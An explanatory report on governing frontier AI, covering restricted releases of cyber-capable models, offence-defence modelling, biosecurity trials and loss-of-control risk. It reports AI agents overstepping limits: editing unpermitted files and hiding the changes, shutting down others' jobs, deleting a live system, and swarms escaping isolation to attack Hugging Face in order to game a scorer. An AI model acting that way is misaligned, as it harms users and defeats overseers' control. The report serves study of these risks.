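# Capability and safety in frontier AI: can one governance model manage systems that are both the most useful and the most risky?

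## What is the tension between capability and safety?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. They are hard to govern because the abilities people want from them, such as finding flaws in software or working for hours unsupervised, are also the ones that could do the most damage. For example, on 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit security flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and said it would not release the model to the public. Instead it gave access, for cybersecurity work only, to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of this restricted release, argues that the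 "same capabilities" that make such models dangerous in the wrong hands make them invaluable for finding and fixing flaws.

### Why "most useful" and "most risky" go together

The idea that the most useful model is also the most risky combines three claims, about misuse, loss of control and conflict of interest. These claims rest on different evidence and need different remedies.

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses a model as a tool. In 2025 Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, though few of the break-ins succeeded, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis of the Mythos decision. The hackers relied on a dual-use capability, a skill that can be used to protect or to harm. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a published account of the model's abilities and test results,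 Anthropic sorts cyber requests by how much innocent use they have. Writing a computer worm has almost no innocent use, developing an exploit (working code that takes advantage of a flaw) has some, and detecting vulnerabilities is mostly innocent but can lead to harm. A developer can block requests for worms with little effect on honest users, but it cannot block vulnerability detection without also denying it to defenders.

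Developers knew before 2026 that cyber skills could be both dangerous and useful. In July 2023, when models were much worse at cyber tasks, OpenAI and other laboratories made voluntary commitments through the White House that listed cyber skills among the dangers to test for and added that such skills might have useful defensive applications. OpenAI reprinted these commitments in *Moving AI governance forward*.

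Loss of control is harm done by a model acting outside what its developer or user authorised, in a way that is hard to stop or reverse. Autonomy makes models useful but also creates this risk. A model that finishes a day's engineering on its own saves someone a day because nobody is checking each step. An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 illustrates the danger. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI παρουσιάζει το Astra ως αφετηρία της εποχής AGI* (2026), unreleased models formed swarms of hundreds of agents during training, got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI software, though no person had told them to.

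Better alignment may not offset the risks that come with greater capability. Alignment is how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. For example, a coding agent that is asked to fix a bug but switches off the failing test instead is poorly aligned. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date, but also as the one that probably carried the greatest alignment-related risk, because people give a more capable model harder work and watch it less. Some critics dispute that the model was so well aligned. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in Zvi's *Claude Mythos*, argues that Anthropic had superficially trained away the visible warning signs. Misuse and loss of control can also occur together. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology,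 raises the possibility that an unauthorised user could set off a loss-of-control incident, perhaps without meaning to.

The company that profits from a model's capability also judges its risk, which is a conflict of interest however capable the model is. Anthropic set a price for Mythos Preview of $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens for partners who had used up their free credits. One of its employees, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final determination of how a new model changes the company's risk assessment. Outsiders find such judgements increasingly hard to check, because Mythos Preview scored at or near the top of many of the objectively marked tests, so Anthropic relied on trends and on its staff's impressions, which it concedes are subjective.

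None of this requires bad faith. Anthropic presumably lost sales by keeping the model off the general market, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, maintains that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead. *After Mythos*, a critique from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the decision responsible but objects that it was voluntary, and that a choice with such consequences should not rest on one developer's judgement. That objection would stand even if Anthropic had judged every point correctly. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can do more to pull its rivals towards good practice, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

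A more capable model can do more harm, but how much harm occurs depends on how people use it and what safeguards its developer adds. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that, less than three months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that blocked hacking and sensitive biological questions. This fits Amodei's view that developers and governments can change the size of the risk.

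OpenAI's leaders are less sure that this works without limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* of 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say their belief that people should stay in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. In a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, they argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If they are right, the gap between a system and its overseers matters even when the system behaves well and has good safeguards.

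### Terms for managing the risk

The terms for control are newer than the terms for risk, and companies do not always use them in the same way. These are the meanings that matter for comparing company policies.

- Safeguards are measures around a model that limit harm: refusals, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring, isolation, and security of the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to attack a power station is a safeguard.
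- A developer safety policy is a company's published set of rules tying stated capability levels to required safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.
- A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a policy or law demands stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the meaning of one, the "Critical" level for cybersecurity: a model at this level, if it has suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to break in through them, with nobody directing it along the way.
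- Tiered access means giving vetted users a stronger or less restricted version of a model than the public gets. Since 6 October 2026 security professionals have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three levels.
- An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, so that its developer can no longer restrict its use. Had Anthropic published the weights of Mythos Preview, it could not afterwards have confined the model to defenders.
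- Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, before or without public release. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it.
- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aviation and energy companies have long written them. OpenAI now prepares one before any large training run that it expects to raise a model's capabilities much, Altman said in remarks reported in Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.
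- An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with some.
- Monitorability is how reliably people can detect a model's unwanted behaviour from its reasoning and actions. An early version of Mythos Preview edited files that it had no permission to edit, then kept the changes out of the version history. The lower the monitorability, the more episodes of that sort go unnoticed.

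### The main actors and models

Anthropic and OpenAI built all the models listed below. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, competes with both, but its parent company is also a vetted launch partner in Anthropic's restricted release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, independently judged Mythos Preview's cyber skills a "step up" on those of other models. The US government has several roles that are hard to reconcile. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release, while the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March 2026, a month before the Mythos announcement.

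- Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 7 April 2026) went to selected cyber defenders only.
- Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 9 June 2026) came out together. Fable 5 is the public model. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Axios reported. In tests of its behaviour Anthropic found Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview, so the newer model was not the better-aligned one.
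- GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) was the company's most cyber-capable model until September 2026. It scored 5.5% on one exploitation test on which its successor scored 100%, by the figures in InfoCom.
- GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 3 September 2026) is the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical cyber threshold. It is also a product for office work: Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, describes a system that operates browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does and carries out multistep tasks.
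- GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) followed in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, covers it together with a sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, and has a chapter on internal deployment.

### What "one governance model" can mean

"One governance model" can refer to a single developer's policy that covers every serious risk from its own models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. Yet the decision to withhold Mythos Preview "does not stem from" the policy's requirements, according to a footnote in the system card. Altman has a different objection to such policies, including OpenAI's, which is that they dealt mainly with the deployment of finished models and had little to do with what happens during training.

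One method may also not fit all risks. Just Security argues that restricted release suits cyber risk unusually well because defenders can use AI-discovered flaws to patch software almost as readily as attackers can use them to break in. No defense against a newly designed pathogen can be rolled out overnight, as a software update can.

"One governance model" can also mean one regulator, a public body with authority over every developer in its territory. Amodei's November 2026 outline for legislation would presumably need such a body, or something close to it. The outline includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors), and control over the overall pace of frontier development. A single regulator could still treat risks differently, requiring a safety case for one and a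 simple incident report for another.

"One governance model" can also mean one set of rules for all developers, whoever enforces it. OpenAI wants international standards that cover open and closed models alike, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) make a more modest proposal in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference. Under their "coordinated governance", countries and companies would share evaluations, verification and incident reports, with a clear division of responsibility, and would respond to each risk according to its urgency and severity. Their survey of 24 countries suggests that much of what even this requires is missing, since fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

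### Five tests

Any of these arrangements has to let defenders benefit. Withholding Mythos Preview from everyone would have left thousands of serious flaws in place for whoever built the next model like it. Anthropic's partner list grew by about 150 organisations in June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), but far more schools, hospitals and utilities run old software.

The arrangement also has to limit misuse, but giving more defenders access makes this harder because each added user is another way a model can leak. Just Security notes that at least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors.

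A governance model has to limit loss of control, and vetting customers does little for that. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examines the threat of a model that abuses the access it already has inside an organisation, for instance by tampering with safety research or planting weaknesses in code. Anthropic rated this risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic's staff were using the model heavily, often without close human involvement, while the public could not use it.

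A governance model has to prevent developers from dropping their precautions when a rival pulls ahead. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 and later cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. OpenAI would benefit if its rivals had to take the same precautions, but its argument could still be right, and its account is some evidence that caution is hard for one company to sustain alone.

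Finally, a governance model has to cover developers who made no voluntary commitments. The 2023 commitments applied to the companies that made them, which intended them to last only until regulation on the same issues came into force. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that little would currently compel the next developer with a comparable model to show Anthropic's restraint. Just Security argues that safeguards work as a strategy only if every model with the dangerous capability has them, including Chinese open models, which no American company's policy can control. Chinese developers have repeatedly matched American frontier models within months, so a restriction that one company imposes on itself may delay the risk only briefly.

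## Why do the skills that help defenders also help attackers?

People who protect computer systems and people who break into them both start by working out how a program can fail. They then do different things with the answer, but a model that is good at finding these failures is useful to both.

### One flaw, two chains

Suppose a program for viewing photographs reads each picture's size from the file without checking that it is correct. A defender or an attacker first has to notice this flaw, perhaps by reading the code or by feeding the program damaged files until it crashes. They then have to judge how serious it is. A crash that only closes the program is a nuisance, but one that lets a stranger's photograph run commands on the device is an emergency, especially if the program is on millions of phones. Finally, they need proof, usually a test file that triggers the fault every time,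 because without it neither can tell a real flaw from a false alarm.

Once they have proved that the flaw exists, the defender and the attacker take different steps. The defender rewrites the code to check the size, makes sure that ordinary photographs still open, and sends out an update. The attacker has to turn the crash into control of the program, usually by combining the flaw with others to get past the computer's remaining protections, and then get the file to a victim without being noticed.

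Defenders deliberately do some of the same work as attackers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity authority, published joint advice in March 2026 on using AI to protect networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the uses they listed included testing whether flaws are exploitable and mapping the paths an attacker could take. A company that pays testers to break into its own network is hiring people with an attacker's skills, and the owner's permission makes the work legitimate. Fixing a flaw can also help attackers directly, because anyone who compares the program before and after the update can see where the flaw was.

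The point where the attacker's steps diverge from the defender's matters because older models were much better at the shared steps than at the attacker's later ones. *Claude Mythos preview* (2026) excerpts Anthropic's post of 7 April, which describes Claude Opus 4.6, a model already on general sale, as extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities but much less effective at creating exploits. Mythos Preview was good at both. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic was most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then join them into a complete attack.

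Only 5 to 6% of discovered vulnerabilities have historically been exploited, according to Just Security. One likely reason is that exploiting them took scarce experts a long time. If a model can do the work in minutes or hours, many flaws that attackers used to ignore become worth attacking.

Defenders have also become faster. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shipped 271 additional fixes in its April release with the help of Mythos Preview, more than 20 times its monthly average, according to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. People at Mozilla still decided what to patch. The source is a sales page, and Mozilla has more security engineers than most organisations that write software, so its results may not be typical.

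### Where the skill comes from

Anthropic says it did not set out to build a hacking model. In its April post, as quoted in *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), it describes the model's cyber skill as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy." This is plausible because a programmer fixing a bug and an attacker looking for a way in both have to follow data through a program and predict what it will do with input its author never expected. Autonomy helps because both jobs involve many failed attempts before one works.

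Outsiders cannot inspect the training, so the statement rests mainly on Anthropic's word, but some measurements fit it. AISI estimates models' "time horizon" on cyber tasks, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model can complete at a given reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate had been eight months. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that makes similar measurements for software engineering, found a doubling time of about 4.2 months over much the same period. The similar rates might mean that the two skills have a common cause, though developers could also have trained for both at once.

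If Anthropic is right, a company that builds a better programming assistant will also make it better at cyberattacks, even if the company doesn't intend to.

### What the UK tests measured

AISI's simplest direct tests of attack skills are "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Each challenge tests a skill in isolation, but a real attack needs dozens of steps in the right order across many machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack.

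"The Last Ones" is a test range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. By May AISI was reporting better results, with 6 of 10 attempts succeeding on The Last Ones and 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

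These networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders and a model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then built a harder test, "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The Last Ones had a planted route to compromise, but Zero Energy's designers planted none. The model got a machine with network access but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems. AISI had predicted that no model released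 in 2026 would manage it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* gives median figures of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

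How the models succeeded matters more to the dual-use question than their score. AISI saw them form hypotheses, design experiments to test those hypotheses, and build or repair their own tools, behavior it had not seen on earlier ranges. A company trying to protect its network would pay for the same security research.

The result does not prove that these models can break into any company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range ran automated protection software, but no human or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had also turned off one group of Windows security features because they did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, which let them skip breaking in from outside. AISI plans to correct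 this in the next version.

The absence of human defenders may matter most, because Zero Energy did not test whether GPT-6 Astra could hide from a security team. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, the model scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on avoiding detection, almost the same as Sol's 51%. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

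However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and that larger budgets or a human guiding the model might improve on them. Many real networks are also in worse shape than the simulated one. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British business networks on their own. But he also stresses that the test gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

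### When more effort favours attackers, and when it favours defenders

If AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, it is not obvious who gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, offer a simple model of this. A system contains N undiscovered flaws. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, measured so that one unit finds one flaw on average. What the attacker wants is zero-days, flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender does not. The expected number is:

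E[zero-days] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed N. The rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Zero-days left to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
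| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both search little for flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching by both sides gives attackers more flaws to exploit. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the attacker rarely finds one that the defender missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that growing investment favours attackers at first and defenders later. They see the same pattern in ground invasions, where a large enough defending army can leave no gap in its line.

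It is hard to say where software stands on this curve in 2026. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost everywhere the company looked, including in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. This suggests that many flaws remain, and that better tools for everyone might therefore help attackers first. The formula also shows why a developer might give defenders a head start. If each side finds five of the ten flaws, the attacker has 2.5 zero-days, but that number falls to one if the defender alone moves up to eight.

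Three of the model's assumptions are questionable. The first is that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If they use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favours the defender. The second is that no new flaws appear. Programmers write new code every day, much of it now with AI, and defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them. The third is that a flaw stops mattering as soon as the defender discovers it, but a real machine stays exposed until somebody installs the update.

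*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that defenders' later advantage exists only if organisations invest in protecting themselves. In the formula, if a defender does nothing, the attacker can use every flaw they find, however good the available tools are. The objection seems right, and it applies most to the organisations with the least money.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask which side the balance favours. "Balance" can refer to the cost of an attack, the damage it does or the incentive to attack first, and the aim is to help defenders whichever side is ahead. That is reasonable advice for a government deciding what research to fund, but a developer deciding whether to release a model cannot avoid the question so easily, because its decision depends on a guess about which side the balance favours.

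Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, consider when publishing research prevents more harm than it enables. They ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and can apply it, whether a good fix exists, and how easily that fix can be spread. For software flaws, the answers favor publishing. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret does little to stop them.

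In Shevlane and Dafoe's other cases, publication helps defenders less. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master-keyed locks, one building at a time. Publishing nuclear engineering research helps defenders even less, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge is no use for building a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against borrowing the publication habits of computer security, since much misuse of AI exploits social arrangements that nobody can patch. In one of their examples, criminals committed fraud by faking a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people cannot simply stop recognising each other by voice.

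A model like Mythos Preview attacks software, so it is closer to the favourable case than most AI misuse is. But a hospital machine that no longer receives updates is more like the master-keyed lock than a phone, because its flaws are hard to fix. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publishing a discovery most helps people who are skilled enough to apply it but not to make it themselves, and ready-made tools extend that group to people with less skill. A model that writes and runs the exploit presumably extends it much further.

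### Why biology is different

In biology, the hard part is fixing the problem. Somebody has to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and give it to people one at a time. For some viruses there may be no vaccine, and there is still none for HIV. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

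But an attacker using biology faces a difficulty that a hacker does not. A model can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, whereas a biological attack requires someone to grow cells and handle liquids by hand, and much of that skill is hard to learn from text. The best public evidence on how much a chatbot helps comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

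The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the stages of building a virus from a genetic sequence. The preregistered main outcome was completion of the three core tasks.

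Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

However, the trial had only nine successes in total, so it could hardly have detected a moderate effect. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they chose afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect from the models of that time but weak evidence against a modest one, and models have improved a great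 deal since.

Other studies are more worrying, though their evidence comes mostly from computer-based tasks rather than laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes one in which novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a summary of AISI's testing up to late 2025 by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. That claim is hard to reconcile with the trial, and the summary gives no figures for it.

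Developers have not yet closed this gap. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection nevertheless concludes that neither model gives novices material help. A trial this small cannot show that, and Reflection's laboratory trials are still in their early stages.

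Defenders gain much less from wide access to help with building biological viruses than from wide access to a model that finds software flaws, so developers have a stronger case for blocking such help outright in biology than in cybersecurity.

### Can developers remove the dangerous part?

One objection is that developers could remove the harmful skill and keep the useful one. They might leave dangerous documents out of the training data, or use "unlearning", which is further training that suppresses particular knowledge.

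Filtering should work best where the dangerous knowledge is specialised. Papers on making viruses more dangerous are a small part of biology, and a model that had never seen them could still explain how cells work. The model would be less useful to the vaccine researchers who need those papers, and it might still be able to use a paper that a user pasted in. Cyber skill is much harder to isolate. The Astra models got through Zero Energy with knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography, which any competent network engineer needs. If Anthropic is right about where the skill comes from, a developer would have to filter out much of programming, and the model would then be poor at helping people write secure software.

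Unlearning has the same problem with overlapping knowledge. Anyone who has the model's weights can also retrain the model, which may bring back the removed skill. This makes unlearning a doubtful protection for open-weight models, where it would matter most.

The best evidence for the objection is that Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws and bad at exploiting them, which shows that the two skills can differ in strength. But nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the company designed this gap, and it narrowed with a more capable model. Preserving the gap would also hurt defenders. If only about one flaw in twenty is ever exploited, a maintainer with a thousand bug reports needs to know which flaws an attacker could use, and the surest way to find out is to try exploiting them.

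Classifiers leave the skill in the model and screen how people use it. *Section 3*, an outside summary of the system card, reports that Anthropic let its partners use Mythos Preview without blocking, but planned to block prohibited uses and most high-risk dual-use requests in future public models with strong cyber skills. Exploit development is in the high-risk group, so blocking it would hinder both criminals planning attacks and testers trying to prove that a flaw is real. To help these testers, Anthropic verifies them and gives them wider access, which it was extending by August, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

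Screening has improved, but it can still be bypassed. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules and several hours for a later model, roughly 40 times as long. As of December 2025, they had still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Classifiers also work only while the developer runs the model, and anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves can leave them out. By AISI's figures, open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier, and Haigh expects them to gain cyber skills comparable to Astra's during 2027.

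## How can a better-behaved model carry a greater risk of loss of control?

A model that misbehaves less often than its predecessor can still do more harm if people assign it more work, check that work less and give it access to more important systems. This is how Anthropic could describe Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk.

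Anthropic had evidence that Mythos Preview behaved better than Opus 4.6. Testers who sought its help with misuse succeeded less than half as often, and behaviour related to deception also fell by more than half. The claim about risk is a judgement rather than a measurement, so its strength depends on the reasoning behind it.

### The mountain guide

Anthropic compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice. But clients hire skilled guides for harder climbs, and these guides can take them to the most remote and dangerous parts of the mountain, where the added danger can outweigh the guide's greater care.

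According to Anthropic, a better-behaved model can carry more risk if it is also more capable, for three reasons. A more capable model does more damage when it acts badly, especially if it is good at hacking. It often solves problems in ways an ordinary user would not expect, so a quick look at its work reveals less. And because it usually gets things right, people let it work alone for longer and with wider access.

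Ritika Verma and Mariami Tkeshelashvili, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, think the mountain-guide analogy is faulty because climbers choose their mountain and their guide. They compare AI to the engine of a passenger plane, and to some extent the plane itself, which people depend on without having chosen the risk. Their objection to the analogy seems fair, but it doesn't undermine the reasoning behind it. It does add that AI can harm people who never chose to use it, as when OpenAI's unreleased models attacked Hugging Face.

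### The arithmetic

Anthropic's reasoning amounts to a multiplication:

expected harm = tasks delegated × rate of unwanted action × share not caught × severity

The first factor is the number of jobs people give the model in a given period. The rate of unwanted action is the fraction of those jobs in which the model does something its developer or user did not authorise. The share not caught is the fraction of these actions that no person, filter or monitor stops in time, and severity is the average harm per uncaught action. Alignment training mainly lowers the rate of unwanted action, while greater capability tends to raise the other three factors.

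The figures below are an illustration and do not describe any real model.

| | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks delegated per day | 1,000 | 30,000 | 30 times higher |
| Rate of unwanted action | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times lower |
| Unwanted actions per day | 1 | 3 | 3 times higher |
| Share not caught | 20% | 40% | 2 times higher |
| Harm per uncaught action | 1 unit | 2 units | 2 times higher |
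| Expected harm per day | 0.2 units | 2.4 units | 12 times higher |

The rate of unwanted action falls tenfold but delegated tasks rise thirtyfold, so incidents triple, before accounting for severity. The other two factors each double, which makes expected harm twelve times as high. The rate would have had to fall 120-fold (30 × 2 × 2) to keep expected harm level. A better-behaved model carries more risk whenever the product of the other three factors rises by more than its rate of unwanted action falls.

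Expected harm per task is nevertheless two and a half times lower with the newer model, so a customer choosing a model for one job should choose the newer one, even though everyone else has more accidents to deal with. When people disagree about whether a new model is "safer", some may be counting harm per task and others total accidents.

The factors also affect each other. People delegate more and check less because the model has behaved well so far. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 practitioners about how outsiders might detect loss of control, and report that human oversight gets worse as agents prove useful. Operators review outputs less critically, lose track of what an agent has done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. In one of their examples from ordinary use, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business,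 AWS, was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. It chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, causing a 13-hour outage.

Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview uses a shorter version of the same calculation. Anthropic first judges how likely the model is to attempt something harmful, then how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. The resulting risk estimate depends mostly on the model's good behaviour and on the chance of catching it when it behaves badly. This is because Mythos Preview could perform most of the harmful actions the report considers, so Anthropic does not rely on the model lacking opportunity, and it generally does not rely on the model lacking technical skill either.

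### Rare failures in heavy use

Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview shows that a low rate of misbehavior can still produce incidents. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none by the final version. But Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents of various kinds while its staff were using the model, nearly all with earlier versions. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation job, it shut down similar jobs belonging to every other user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another version posted internal code on a public website against the user's wishes.

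Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish the task by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. That is reassuring about the model's aims, but other researchers still lost the computing jobs they were running on the server. The company also admits that it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first gave them to staff.

### The incidents of summer 2026

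Much larger failures followed in July. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other managed to communicate, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack.

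The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer, not to steal the answers. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so the finer details are less certain than the overall findings.

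OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating, but they carried on because they thought the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so days of hacking gained them nothing.

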